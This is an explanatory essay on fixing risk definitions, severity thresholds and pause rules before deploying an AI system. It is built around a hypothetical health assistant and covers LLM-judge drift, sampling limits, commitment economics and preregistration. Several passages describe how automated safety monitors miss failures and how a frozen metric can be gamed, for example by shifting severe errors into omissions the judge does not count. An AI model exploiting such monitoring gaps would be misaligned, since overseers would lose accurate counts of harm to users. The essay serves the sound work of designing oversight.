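# Fixing Risk Definitions and Severity Thresholds Before Deployment

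## What is fixed, when it is fixed, and what can still change

Anyone who puts an AI system into service has to decide what counts as a failure, how bad each kind of failure is, and how many failures call for a response. Some organisations write these rules down before the system starts and commit to leaving them unchanged for a stated period, which is called a freeze or lock. Clinical trials and disease surveillance relied on fixed definitions long before AI companies did. The idea is that people choose a standard more soberly before they know which answer will cost them money. The obvious worry is that the rules cannot list failures nobody has thought of.

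### A health assistant and its pause rule

Suppose a company's assistant answers health questions from the public in about a million conversations a week. Before launch, the company defines four severity levels by the harm that following the advice could cause: mild (level 1), moderate (level 2), severe (level 3), and death (level 4). It also decides to pause the assistant if it finds more than 5 cases at level 3 or 4 per 10,000 conversations in a week.

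The company is imaginary, but each part of the example has a counterpart in practice. The levels follow the World Health Organization's harm classes (none, mild, moderate, severe, death), which clinicians applied to harmful treatment suggestions in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026). The pause resembles one in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which describes a coaching chatbot for people in therapy. A second language model reads every conversation as it happens. At lower levels of concern, the system responds with a check-in and a list of resources. If there are signs of a serious safety problem, it pauses the conversation, shows crisis resources and alerts the client's treating provider. The company's rule would take the whole assistant offline rather than pause one conversation.

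A Boston clinic has tried stop criteria with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a doctor watched each of 100 patients chat with AMIE, Google's diagnostic system, before an urgent-care visit. The doctors could interrupt on four grounds set beforehand: an immediate concern about harm to the patient or others, significant distress over the AI, a potential for clinical harm that the doctor noticed, or a request from the patient to stop. Nobody had to interrupt. But with only 100 conversations, the true rate could still be about 3%, or 300 per 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. The company's threshold is sixty times lower, so a trial of that size could show that the stop criteria are workable but very little about whether the assistant would stay under the threshold.

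### The parts of the rule

The pause rule fits into a sentence, yet a company that wants to freeze it has five things to write down:

- the definitions, which state what counts as a given kind of failure;
- the severity thresholds, the points at which a case moves from one level to the next;
- the action threshold, here 5 per 10,000 in a week, together with the response it triggers;
- the judge, meaning the person or model that applies the definitions to cases, and the judge's instructions;
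- the sampling, which determines which conversations reach the judge.

El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that test suites, thresholds and grading logic belong in the audit record because they determine whether a company deploys a system or rolls it back.

The definition of a risk determines which failures can be counted. If the company defines a level 3 case as a statement that could cause severe harm, it cannot count a reply that explains heartburn correctly but never tells a man with chest pain to call an ambulance, because the harm comes from what the reply omits. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on consultations of the kind that general doctors send to specialists. They found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors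 were omissions. Because the cases came from specialist referrals, these percentages do not estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong. But if the assistant's errors had the same mix, a company that applied the narrow definition correctly could still miss four in five severe errors.

Severity thresholds need words as well as numbers. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes a scale for professional uses of AI, fixed before data collection and based on whether harm can be reversed. High risk means serious harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse, and medium risk means harm that someone can detect and address. This is a usable line between levels 2 and 3, but a judge must still decide whether, for example, the harm from a three-day delay in treating an infection is reversible.

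People applying the same written criteria often disagree about harm. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, Korean nurses using the same standard harm scale had a kappa of 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, family doctors and a research team agreed in 69% of 335 cases on whether avoidable harm had occurred. The doctors often saw harm where the researchers saw poor care that had hurt nobody.

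Model judges can also be insensitive to a criterion's wording, even when its meaning is reversed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept health conversations and answers fixed and reversed the meaning of the grading criterion, so a judge that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time. The verdict flipped in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA, two families of openly available models. A second model wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them by hand only qualitatively, so some of the failures may lie in the criteria. Stronger judges may also do better. Even so, the gap is far too wide for a company to assume that fixing a definition's text also fixes how a model judge applies it.

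Small conventions in the judge's instructions also change the count. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* used the more severe label when two clinicians disagreed. A company that used the milder label in those cases would report fewer level 3 cases, even with the same conversations, definitions and judges.

Poor sampling can make the pause rule unreliable even when everything else is fixed. Few companies can afford human review of a million conversations, and *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployed system in which people recheck about 300 items a week, with extra weight on newer ones. That may be enough to check an LLM judge, but it is far too few for the pause rule. If the true rate of severe cases were 4 per 10,000, a random sample of 300 would include one in about one week in nine, and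 that single case would give an estimated rate of 33 per 10,000 and pause the assistant. Scoring 10,000 conversations a week helps less than one might expect, because at the same true rate, chance alone would produce 6 or more severe cases in about one week in five.

The choice of cases matters as much as their number. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduces mental-health tests built around cases that existing models were handling badly, and warns that their error rates do not represent average traffic. If the health company started adding user complaints to its sample midyear, its reported rate would rise even if the assistant stayed the same.

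### How the count moves when the rule does not

Suppose the company freezes its definitions and thresholds, has a model judge score all one million conversations, and sees the weekly figure change. That change could have at least four causes.

System drift is a change in the behaviour of the system being judged, here the assistant, and is what the company wants to detect. Judge drift is a change in how the judge scores the same case. Criteria drift is a change in the criteria that comes from looking at cases. The users or their questions may also change while the assistant, the judge and the criteria stay the same.

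The meaning of "judge drift" varies in the literature. *PromptOps* (2026) applies the term to a judge that loses agreement with human raters because the stream of cases has changed, even if the judge model has not. This problem has a different cause and remedy from a change in the judge model, and it belongs with changes in users and cases.

A stricter judge can cause the company to pause an assistant that has not changed. Suppose the true rate is 4 severe cases per 10,000 conversations, or 400 a week, which is under the limit of 500. If the judge then starts counting 30% more cases as severe, the reported rate rises to 5.2 per 10,000, or 520 a week, and the company pauses the assistant.

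| What happened | True rate per 10,000 | Cases reported per true case | Reported rate | Pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 1.0 | 4.0 | No |
| The judge became stricter | 4 | 1.3 | 5.2 | Yes |
| The assistant got worse | 5.2 | 1.0 | 5.2 | Yes |
| The assistant got much worse, the judge laxer | 7 | 0.7 | 4.9 | No |

The two rows that end in a pause look identical on the company's dashboard. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) treats this ambiguity as the central problem of automated monitoring, because a team may roll back a healthy version if it wrongly blames the product, or let a real regression through if it wrongly blames the judge. The last row is worse, because no alarm prompts anyone to look. Severe cases have risen by three quarters, from 400 to 700 a week, but the company sees only 490. As Li points out, a judge that has become more lenient cannot set off an alarm that fires only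 when things seem to get worse.

A judge model's scores can shift noticeably when its version or prompt changes. Li had two versions of a judge model score the same set of about 1,500 assistant answers and about 1,500 summaries, on nine criteria in all. The newer version gave higher average scores on eight of the nine, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the older version received a stricter prompt, which included an instruction to choose the lower score when unsure, its averages fell on eight of the nine, by as much as 0.23. A vendor can change the model version without telling the customer, so a company may believe its judge is fixed when only the service's name has stayed the same. One defence is to have the judge regularly rescore an anchor set, which is a fixed batch of cases with fixed human labels.

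For rare failures, a much smaller shift is enough. The judge in the example can still catch every true case and begin to flag 1.2 harmless conversations in every 10,000, without becoming 30% stricter in general. That is a false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases that a detector flags) of 0.012%, and the old and new judges would agree on more than 99.98% of conversations. High raw agreement therefore offers little reassurance that the measured rate has stayed the same. The doctors in *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* agreed on 92.9% of 3,447 cases, but their kappa was only 0.12, because harm was so rare that answering "no" to most cases produced most of the agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* warns that signs of psychosis, mania and suicidal thinking are so uncommon in its users' chats that small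 differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly.

Criteria drift is harder to classify as an error. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *Who Validates the Validators?* after watching nine practitioners grade a language model's output. Several wanted to add criteria when they saw new types of bad output, though the software did not let them go back and do so, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. At the health company, reviewers who have read hundreds of slightly wrong doses might come to rate such an error as moderate, either because they have learned something about medicine or because they have got used to the error. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same doubt about how far its own participants had refined their standards and how far they had reacted to the particular outputs in front of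 them. If the reviewers change the written rule, the company can see the change, but if they reinterpret the rule without saying so, the effect on the count is the same as that of judge drift.

The effect of a change in users can be calculated in the same way as the effect of a change in the judge. Suppose the assistant makes 2 severe errors per 10,000 conversations on general questions and 22 per 10,000 on questions about drug doses, and dose questions make up a tenth of the traffic. The overall rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 22 = 4 per 10,000. If a pharmacy chain starts sending its customers to the assistant and the share of dose questions doubles, the rate rises to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 22 = 6. This time the increase is real, and the pause may well be justified because more people are receiving dangerous advice. Rolling back to last month's version would not help, because the assistant itself has not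 changed.

The medical standard can also change. A definition of a dangerous dose that matched the guidelines at launch may be wrong two years later because it was frozen. Tempest-Walters notes that scores tied to an old policy can become systematically misaligned without any change in the AI model.

### Set in advance, but not for ever

A frozen rule can still be changed later, so that last case is not a strong objection to freezing. A rule is set in advance if it exists before the cases it will be used to judge, even if it is later amended. The company could lock its definitions for three months, collect objections in the meantime, and apply any amendment (a dated, reasoned change, made by a procedure that was itself set in advance) only to later weeks. It would give up the freedom to redefine "severe" on the Friday when the count stands at 5.2.

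Most working proposals take this form. Tempest-Walters fixes the severity scale before data collection but allows numbered versions of the wider scheme, and marks each record with the number of the version that produced it. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, revised grading instructions must pass a manual review before they go live, and the team keeps the old instructions in case it has to restore them.

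A rule set in advance can still be imprecise. Brodeur and colleagues set their third stop criterion, a potential for clinical harm, before the first patient, but left doctors to judge what met it. Such a criterion can cover dangers that nobody listed. It also allows more judge drift, because two doctors, or the same doctor in April and November, may set the threshold differently.

### Two claims to test

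*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends that thresholds for tests of dangerous AI capabilities be agreed in the design phase, "not debated during evaluation". But it also acknowledges that defining every threat beforehand is often unfeasible, and advises developers to refine their list of threats as they go.

The first claim is that a freeze protects judgement from drift and pressure. This is true only if standards slip when nobody has fixed them, and if fixing them reduces the slippage. In the worked example, the company's definitions and thresholds never changed, but the judge still moved the count across the threshold, so a freeze on paper offers limited protection.

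The second claim is that a freeze leaves the organisation blind to emerging failure modes, which are kinds of failure that the fixed definitions omit or rate too low. For example, after an update the health assistant might begin to agree with whatever diagnosis users bring to it. Each reply would rate level 1 at most, so the weekly count of severe cases would not change, even if people who came back ten times put off seeing a doctor. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* reports that continuing human review found gaps of this sort in the grading instructions, which the drift statistics could not reveal. Shankar and colleagues go further and argue that people cannot fully determine their criteria before they have judged any outputs. However, a missed failure counts against freezing only if a more flexible standard would have caught it sooner, which is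 much harder to establish than the miss itself.

The evidence on these claims varies widely in kind and strength. Theory can show under what conditions a fixed rule beats case-by-case discretion, but not how often those conditions occur. Experiments can show whether people's standards shift as they judge a series of cases, though the participants usually have little at stake. Studies of AI evaluations can hold one part of the rule fixed and measure how much changing another part affects the result. Medical and public-health records can show how long-running counts behaved when a definition stayed fixed or changed. Accident reports can show in detail how a failure got past agreed criteria, but they leave out the cases where the criteria worked. Company policies can show what developers promised and when they revised it, but not what they would have done under a stricter or looser promise.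 Procedures for controlled revision can show whether an organisation can change a rule and still compare this year's count with last year's.

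## Theoretical arguments for and against deciding the rules in advance

One argument against a freeze is that it can only make things worse, because a team that decides as it goes can always do what a rule would have required, or take a better option if it sees one. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that this reasoning fails when other people act on what they expect the team to decide.

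### Why a promise can beat good judgement

Their simplest example is a flood plain. The best outcome for society is that nobody builds houses there. But once houses are standing, the government's best choice is to protect them with costly dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build on the plain, and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees. If people had believed that the government would never protect the plain, they would have lived elsewhere. The government got the worse outcome even though it made the best choice available at each point.

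Kydland and Prescott assume a policymaker who considers the whole future and pursues a goal that everyone shares, so the result does not depend on short-sightedness or bad faith. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, finds the result surprising because it holds even in a society of identical households.

A two-period version shows where the loss comes from. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and people choose actions x₁ and x₂. Because people look ahead, x₁ depends on π₂ as well as π₁. But a government that chooses π₂ only when the second period arrives takes x₁ as given, and so ignores the effect of π₂ on x₁. Its choice matches the best plan only if π₂ has no effect on x₁, or if a small change in x₁ would not affect overall welfare. Economists call this a time-consistency problem, and the background paper for the pair's 2004 Nobel Prize presents it as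 the article's main insight.

The best-known application is inflation. In the model, unemployment is u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*, where x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expect, λ is a positive constant and u* is the natural rate of unemployment. A government that chooses x again each period can lower unemployment by creating more inflation than people expect. But people come to expect the higher inflation, so the country ends up with that inflation and the same unemployment it would have had under stable prices.

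At the health company, the engineers' preparation before launch corresponds to the houses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause costs the company 100 and prevents harm to users worth 90. When the count is 5.2 per 10,000, managers who weigh both figures honestly will relax the threshold and keep the assistant running. But before launch, the engineers had to decide whether to spend 30 on safeguards that cut the chance of crossing the threshold from 50% to 10%. They are accountable for the cost of safeguards and pauses but not for harm to users. If they expect managers to enforce the pause, the safeguards save them an expected 0.4 × 100 = 40, so they build the safeguards. If they expect managers to relax the threshold, the safeguards save them nothing, so they don't.

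With a rule that everyone believes, the expected total cost is 30 + 0.1 × 100 = 40. With discretion, it is 0.5 × 90 = 45. The rule does better even though each pause, taken alone, costs more than the harm it prevents. The rule would do worse if a pause prevented harm worth only 70, because discretion would then cost 35 and the rule would still cost 40. The argument also assumes that managers cannot inspect the safeguards. If they could, they could require them directly and would not need the rule, just as a ban on building would make promises about levees unnecessary.

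A freeze can be worse than no freeze if people doubt that it will hold. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) models a policymaker who makes the best plan and then breaks it with a constant probability, which is zero under full commitment and one under full discretion. In the company's case, if the engineers think a pause will go ahead with probability q, they expect safeguards to save them 40q and build them only if q is above 0.75. At q = 0.7 they build none, but the company still pauses most of the times it crosses the threshold. The expected cost is then 0.5 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 90) = 48.5, which is higher than under open discretion.

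Managers may also misjudge the harm. Someone whose bonus depends on the assistant might estimate it at 50 when it is 90. Kydland and Prescott do not need this assumption, and say that policymakers should lose their discretion for reasons other than being "stupid or evil". Such misjudgment would strengthen the case for a freeze, but only experiments can show whether it occurs. However, discretion may give the company flexibility it needs. Orphanides (1999) added such a benefit to a model of this kind and found that a rule was still the best choice only in certain circumstances.

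### Choosing a definition after seeing the results

Whatever the team expects to find, freezing the definition also guards against the higher chance of a false pass that comes from trying several definitions. Suppose the health company tests its assistant before launch and has five reasonable definitions of a severe error. One includes omissions, and another excludes conversations in which the user ignored a warning. Under each definition, an unsafe assistant has a 5% chance of passing, independently of the other results. If the team fixes one definition beforehand, the chance stays at 5%. If the team can look at the results and then use any definition under which the assistant passes, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 22.6%.

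Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that choosing an analysis after seeing the data is a problem even when a researcher runs only one, if they would have run a different one had the data come out differently. The problem therefore isn't limited to cheating, where a team tries several definitions and reports the most favorable. One of their examples is a psychology study by Beall and Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. A pattern for pink alone would also have fitted the theory. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all other days, while a similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25.

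Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis from earlier research. Gelman and Loken accept this but do not think it answers the objection, because one scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical tests. The health company's reviewers could make the same mistake in good faith. They might notice that many severe cases involve users who ignored a warning, and decide for good reasons that such cases should not count. If most of the cases had been omissions, they might have found equally good reasons to exclude those. Their chance of passing an unsafe assistant is between 5% and 22.6%, depending on how often their reasoning leads them to a definition under which it passes.

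The 22.6% figure is too high for most real sets of definitions because their errors overlap. Five definitions that score the same conversations will often fail together, for example because the sample contained few dangerous questions. A second definition adds to the risk only when it passes an unsafe assistant that the first would have stopped. If the five always erred together, having a choice would leave the chance of passing an unsafe assistant at 5%. For an intermediate case, suppose a shared cause makes all five err 4% of the time, and each also errs independently often enough to bring its total error rate to 5%. The chance that at least one passes the unsafe assistant is then about 8.9%.

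The freedom to choose a definition after seeing the results matters most when the results are close to the threshold. Gelman and Loken note that large effects and large samples make the problem much less serious, and an assistant with 40 severe errors per 10,000 conversations would probably fail under every definition. This freedom also matters more for a launch decision than for a weekly count. If errors are independent from week to week, a team using a fixed definition that misses an unsafe assistant 5% of the time takes 1.05 weeks on average to catch it, and a team free to choose among five such definitions takes 1.29. But a launch decision is made only once, and a team that has found a lenient definition is likely to keep using it.

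Gekker and colleagues give a more practical reason for settling thresholds for dangerous capabilities at the design stage. If experts disagree during design, they can still adjust the test, but if they disagree about the final results, the decision-maker has no usable answer. Gekker and colleagues want thresholds that are fairly easy to measure, correspond closely to a particular threat, and allow experts to agree on whether a result has crossed them. In their example, an AI system crosses the threshold if it can write malicious code and spread it through an infrastructure operator's network with a high probability of going undetected by standard security products. A company would still have to define "high probability" and "standard security products" in advance, or its experts could choose the definitions after seeing the results. The advice is based on practitioners' experience, and Gekker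 and colleagues leave experimental validation to future work.

Gelman and Loken themselves have doubts about preregistration, the practice of fixing a study's data collection and analysis before the data come in. They write that they learned much of what they know by looking at data, and that they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses beforehand. When new data are easy to collect, they suggest exploring freely in one study and then repeating it under a fixed plan. They cite the psychologists Nosek, Spies and Motyl, who repeated a study after getting a statistically significant result. The second study had, by the psychologists' estimate, a 99% chance of detecting an effect of the size first found, but it found nothing significant. The health company could likewise let reviewers revise their definitions during a pilot, then freeze the definitions before scoring new conversations.

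### When writing a rule early costs more

Lawyers have a similar debate about rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule because its content is set before anyone drives, while "drive with reasonable care" is a standard because a court decides what it required after the accident. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that a rule usually costs more to write, while a standard costs more each time someone has to work out what it means. Rules therefore suit situations that recur often, and standards suit those that are rare or vary widely.

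Whether a definition saves time overall depends on how often the failure occurs. Suppose experts at the health company need 60 hours to write and test a definition of one kind of failure. A reviewer with the definition spends 5 minutes on each case, while a clinician without it spends 35 minutes reasoning from general principles. The definition saves half an hour per case, so it recovers the 60 hours after 120 cases. At the rates in the earlier example, there are 220 severe drug-dose errors a week, so a definition for them would recover that time within a week if people reviewed every error. For a kind of failure that occurs once a month, it would take ten years.

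This is a reason not to try to list every conceivable failure before launch, and to leave rare ones to a general standard. The "potential for clinical harm" criterion in the Boston trial of AMIE was such a standard. Kaplow also distinguishes when a rule is set from how complex it is. If a definition doesn't cover omissions, the company can write a more detailed one in advance instead of relying on case-by-case judgement.

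The break-even calculation assumes that the clinician who decides later has no more stake in the answer than the experts who would have written the definition. That may be true of a hospital reviewer with no stake in the product, but it is much less likely to be true of the product team when the count is just above the limit. A company therefore gains most from fixing in advance the parts of a rule that determine whether it must pause, even where a standard would be cheaper to apply.

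### When the measure becomes a target

Another advantage of a written rule, according to Kaplow, is that people are more likely to follow it if they can easily find out what it requires. Engineers can build to a written definition, but they can follow it too closely. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical measure tends to stop tracking what it once tracked when people start using it for control.

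Suppose the company freezes a definition that counts harmful statements but not harmful omissions. At launch, the assistant makes 4 severe statements and 16 severe omissions per 10,000 conversations, and the company reports 4. Engineers then train the assistant to score well under the definition. It starts giving shorter and vaguer answers, severe statements fall to 2, and severe omissions rise to 20. The company now reports half its original rate, although the true rate has risen from 20 to 22.

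Goodhart's law and the commitment argument both rest on the fact that people adapt to the rule they expect. Kydland and Prescott draw on a related point by the economist Robert Lucas: when policy changes, people change how they make decisions, so estimates from their earlier behaviour no longer hold. Engineers who fear a pause may build real safeguards or may shift the errors to places the judge does not check, and they will be tempted to do whichever is easier. A freeze therefore improves behaviour only if gaming the definition is harder than meeting its purpose.

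Keeping the rules secret makes them harder to game, but it also weakens the company's commitment to them. Kydland and Prescott want rules simple enough for everyone to see when a policymaker departs from them, and people outside the review team can't see this if they don't know the rules. The company can get some of the benefits of both secrecy and commitment by publishing its definitions and thresholds but withholding the test conversations from the engineers. This would stop the engineers from training on the test cases, but it wouldn't fix the definition's failure to cover omissions.

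Discretion is open to gaming too, since engineers who know a reviewer's tastes can train the assistant to please that reviewer. Changing the standard makes this harder only if they cannot predict the changes. Preregistration can also become a goal in itself. The Psychonomic Society's *You must tug that thread* warns that treating it as a gold standard may reward poor behaviour, because a scientist who would hide unwelcome analyses will also be willing to overlook signs of bad data. An AI company could likewise cite its fixed thresholds as proof of care and never look for failures they don't cover.

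### A fixed plan cannot repair a weak theory

Szollosi and colleagues make a deeper objection in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, which first circulated in 2019 under the title "Preregistration is redundant, at best". They reject both the strong argument that preregistration solves statistical problems, such as error rates that rise with the number of tests, and the weak argument that it nudges researchers to think harder about their theories and methods. In their view, what researchers can learn from a test depends entirely on how well the statistical model matches the theory behind it. If the match is poor, better statistics will help little, and they see little reason to expect preregistration to produce better theories.

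The health company's theory is its account of how an assistant hurts people. If the company believes that harm comes from false statements, freezing that definition will make its counts consistent but no more informative about omissions. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, whose staff apply behavioural science to policy, accepted this part of the argument in a published response, writing that practical applications are only as good as the theories behind them.

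The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers replied in *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"*. He agreed with almost all of the original paper's main arguments and conceded that in a perfect world strong theory would sufficiently constrain the analysis. But he argued that in the real world even astrophysicists need a barrier between the analyst and the data, and that preregistration is a pragmatic way to provide one. Donkin and Szollosi then explained in *Unpacking the Disagreement* that by "redundant" they had meant only that preregistration is not diagnostic of good science, a claim someone can accept and still want researchers to preregister.

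Other defenders also make fairly modest claims. Lakens (2024), in *New paper*, writes that preregistration lets others judge how severe a test was, meaning how likely it was to expose a false claim. Nosek, Beck and colleagues argue in *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* (2019) that it separates planned from unplanned work and reduces flexibility that researchers do not notice. They add that planning takes practice and that reporting what actually happened still takes judgement. *Why preregistration is not redundant* (2019) defends preregistration as harm reduction.

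The main disagreement is over how far a theory alone can determine the analysis. In slides from 2025, Lakens quotes Szollosi and colleagues as saying that statistical problems become irrelevant because theories dictate which comparisons are necessary. Beall and Tracy's study of red and pink shirts suggests otherwise, because their theory would have allowed an analysis of red, pink or both. Szollosi and colleagues could answer that such a loose theory was not ready to be tested. AI companies can hardly use that answer, because they have to decide whether to pause their systems long before anyone has a good theory of how those systems fail.

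Data on published studies give the defenders limited support. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. They expected a lower proportion of positive results in the preregistered studies but did not find one. Researchers may have followed their plans loosely, or the two groups may have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show that a strictly enforced plan has no effect. Clinical trials offer a better test because registration is often compulsory.

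Szollosi and colleagues' objection is a strong reason not to treat a pass under frozen definitions as evidence that an assistant is safe. It is not an argument for flexible definitions, because a weak definition that reviewers can reinterpret still misses omissions and also lets them choose a convenient result.

### How long should a freeze last?

If the definitions turn out to have gaps, the company will have to reopen them at some point. A simple illustrative model shows how the interval between reviews might depend on the costs involved. L new failure modes appear each month, on average. Each one costs c a month until the next review, when it is found and added to the definitions. Each review costs k, and the reviews are T months apart.

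About LT new failure modes appear between two reviews. Some arrive just after a review and some just before the next, so on average each does harm for T/2 months. The cost of harm per interval is therefore LT × c × T/2, which comes to LcT/2 a month. Reviews add k/T a month, which gives

average monthly cost = LcT/2 + k/T.

The first term rises with T and the second falls, so their sum is smallest where its derivative, Lc/2 − k/T², is zero. This gives an interval of T = √(2k/(Lc)).

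Suppose a new failure mode appears every four months on average (L = 0.25), each costs 8 units a month (c = 8), and a review costs 16 units (k = 16). The best interval between reviews is √(32/2) = 4 months.

| Months between reviews | Harm per month | Reviews per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 1.3 | 13.3 |

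Any interval from two to eight months costs at most a quarter more than the best one, so the company does not need precise figures to choose sensibly. The best interval is also inversely proportional to the square root of the rate at which new failure modes arrive, so if they arrived four times as often, it would fall only by half, to two months.

The model leaves out several things that could change the answer substantially. It assumes that every review finds every new failure mode. If a review found each one only half the time, the average delay would be 3T/2, the best interval would fall to about 2.3 months, and the monthly cost would rise to 13.9. The model also ignores that reopening the rules lets managers relax them and makes later counts harder to compare with earlier ones. If these effects added 20 to the cost of each review, the best interval would be six months.

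New failure modes do not arrive at a steady rate either. They probably cluster after changes to the assistant, which is a reason to tie reviews to updates as well as to the calendar. They also differ in severity, and few people would wait four months for the next meeting to address a failure that was killing users. Finally, the company cannot know L before launch. It can estimate L only from the failure modes it has found, so a company that rarely looks will believe that new ones are rare and see no reason to look more often.

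### Breaking the rule at a price

A freeze therefore needs some way to deal with events that cannot wait. Kydland and Prescott suggest making policy rules slow and difficult to change "in all but emergency situations". They also suggest that new monetary and fiscal rules take effect only after a two-year delay. But a team that wants to keep its product running can describe almost any situation as an emergency.

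Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model of a central bank allows exceptions to a commitment but penalizes them. The government appoints a central banker who cares more about inflation than it does, which keeps inflation low in ordinary times but makes the bank respond too little to economic shocks. The government can dismiss the banker, but it suffers a penalty for doing so, which deters it in ordinary times. After an extreme shock, the threat of dismissal becomes credible, and the banker gives way. The government thus gets most of the credibility of a fixed rule, with some flexibility after extreme shocks.

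At the health company, a safety officer could hold the power to pause the assistant, and the board could overrule the officer by accepting a burden of 30, perhaps by publishing its reasons and submitting to an outside review. In an ordinary week, keeping the assistant running avoids a loss of 100 and causes harm of 90. The net gain of 10 is less than the burden of 30, so the board lets the pause go ahead, and engineers who foresee this build their safeguards. If the local emergency telephone lines failed and many people had nowhere else to ask, a pause might cause a loss of 300. Overruling the officer would then gain 210, so the board would accept the burden and do it.

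Only exceptions that relax the rule need to carry a penalty. Kydland and Prescott's argument guards against the temptation to keep the assistant online, so the company loses little by letting the safety officer add a newly discovered failure mode, or pause the assistant below the threshold, without penalty. This would cause some false alarms, but it would shorten the delay that makes long freezes harmful in the review model.

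Setting the price of an exception is harder than the example suggests. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, note that stronger commitments cost more to break, which makes policymakers reluctant to adopt them. A company facing a very high price might avoid the freeze or write its definitions so vaguely that it never had to break them. With a low price, expectations can make exceptions worthwhile. If pharmacies that rely on the assistant believe it will pause when it should, they keep a telephone line staffed, a pause costs 100, and the board allows it. If they believe the board will give way, they close the line, a pause costs 150, and the board pays 30 to keep the assistant running because doing so saves 60. The pharmacies' expectations are correct in both cases, as were those of the people who built on the flood plain.

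The penalty for overriding a commitment also depends on who notices and objects. In a later article, Lohmann criticises models that treat the political penalty for overriding an institution as either infinite or zero. Some breaches destroy an institution's credibility, while others pass without anyone caring enough to object. If the company's freeze exists only in an internal document, the board can overrule the safety officer with almost no penalty.

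## Experiments on whether people's standards shift while they judge

A freeze can stop a board from relaxing a threshold, but it does much less to stop a reviewer from unknowingly reading the same definition more broadly in November than in April. Psychologists have tested for this kind of change by showing people a long series of cases and checking whether they judge similar cases differently later.

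### Calling purple dots blue

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed Harvard students 1,000 coloured dots, each for half a second, and asked whether each was blue. The colours ran in 100 small steps from very purple to very blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, the share of blue dots stayed at 50% for the first 200 dots, fell in steps to 40%, 28% and 16%, and was 6% from the 351st dot onwards.

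The students who saw a steady share of blue dots judged the last 200 dots much as they had the first 200. Those who saw blue dots become rare began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Levari and colleagues named this prevalence-induced concept change, meaning that people widen their idea of what counts as an example of something when examples become rare. They ran seven versions of the experiment, each with a comparison group that saw a constant share.

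| Students | What they judged | Share of targets | Special condition | Change in the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Dots | 50% to 6% | None | Broader |
| 39 | Dots | 50% to 6% | Warning that blue dots would become rarer | Broader |
| 91 | Dots | 50% to 6% | Instruction to be consistent, with or without a bonus | Broader in every group |
| 37 | Dots | 50% to 6% | Sudden drop for some students | Broader, by about the same amount |
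| 22 | Dots | 6% to 50% | None | Narrower |
| 48 | Faces | 50% to 6% | None | Broader |
| 84 | Research proposals | 33% to 4% | None | Broader |

In the version with faces, students saw 800 computer-generated faces and decided whether each person was a threat. The faces came from a series of 60, which the researchers made by blending the faces that earlier raters had found most and least threatening. As threatening faces became rare, students began to see threats in milder faces that they had previously judged harmless.

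The experiment with research proposals is the closest to a safety review. Students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals, which the researchers had sorted into ethical, ambiguous and unethical using online ratings. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching, tell them it relieves itching, and record their reactions. Once unethical proposals had become rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones than they had at the start.

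Asking people to be consistent did not prevent the shift. The researchers told some students to do their best to answer the same way if they saw a dot again. They gave others the same instruction and also offered a $10 bonus to each of the five most consistent participants. The paper reports the shift as curves and regression coefficients, which do not translate directly into a share of changed answers. Relative to the steady group, the coefficient was 22.0 for students with no instruction to be consistent, 27.8 for those with the instruction alone and 15.3 for those who could also win the bonus. By this measure, the bonus group shifted about 30% less than the students with no instruction, while the instruction alone did not help and may have increased the shift. A small chance of winning $10 is a weak incentive, so people with more to lose might shift less.

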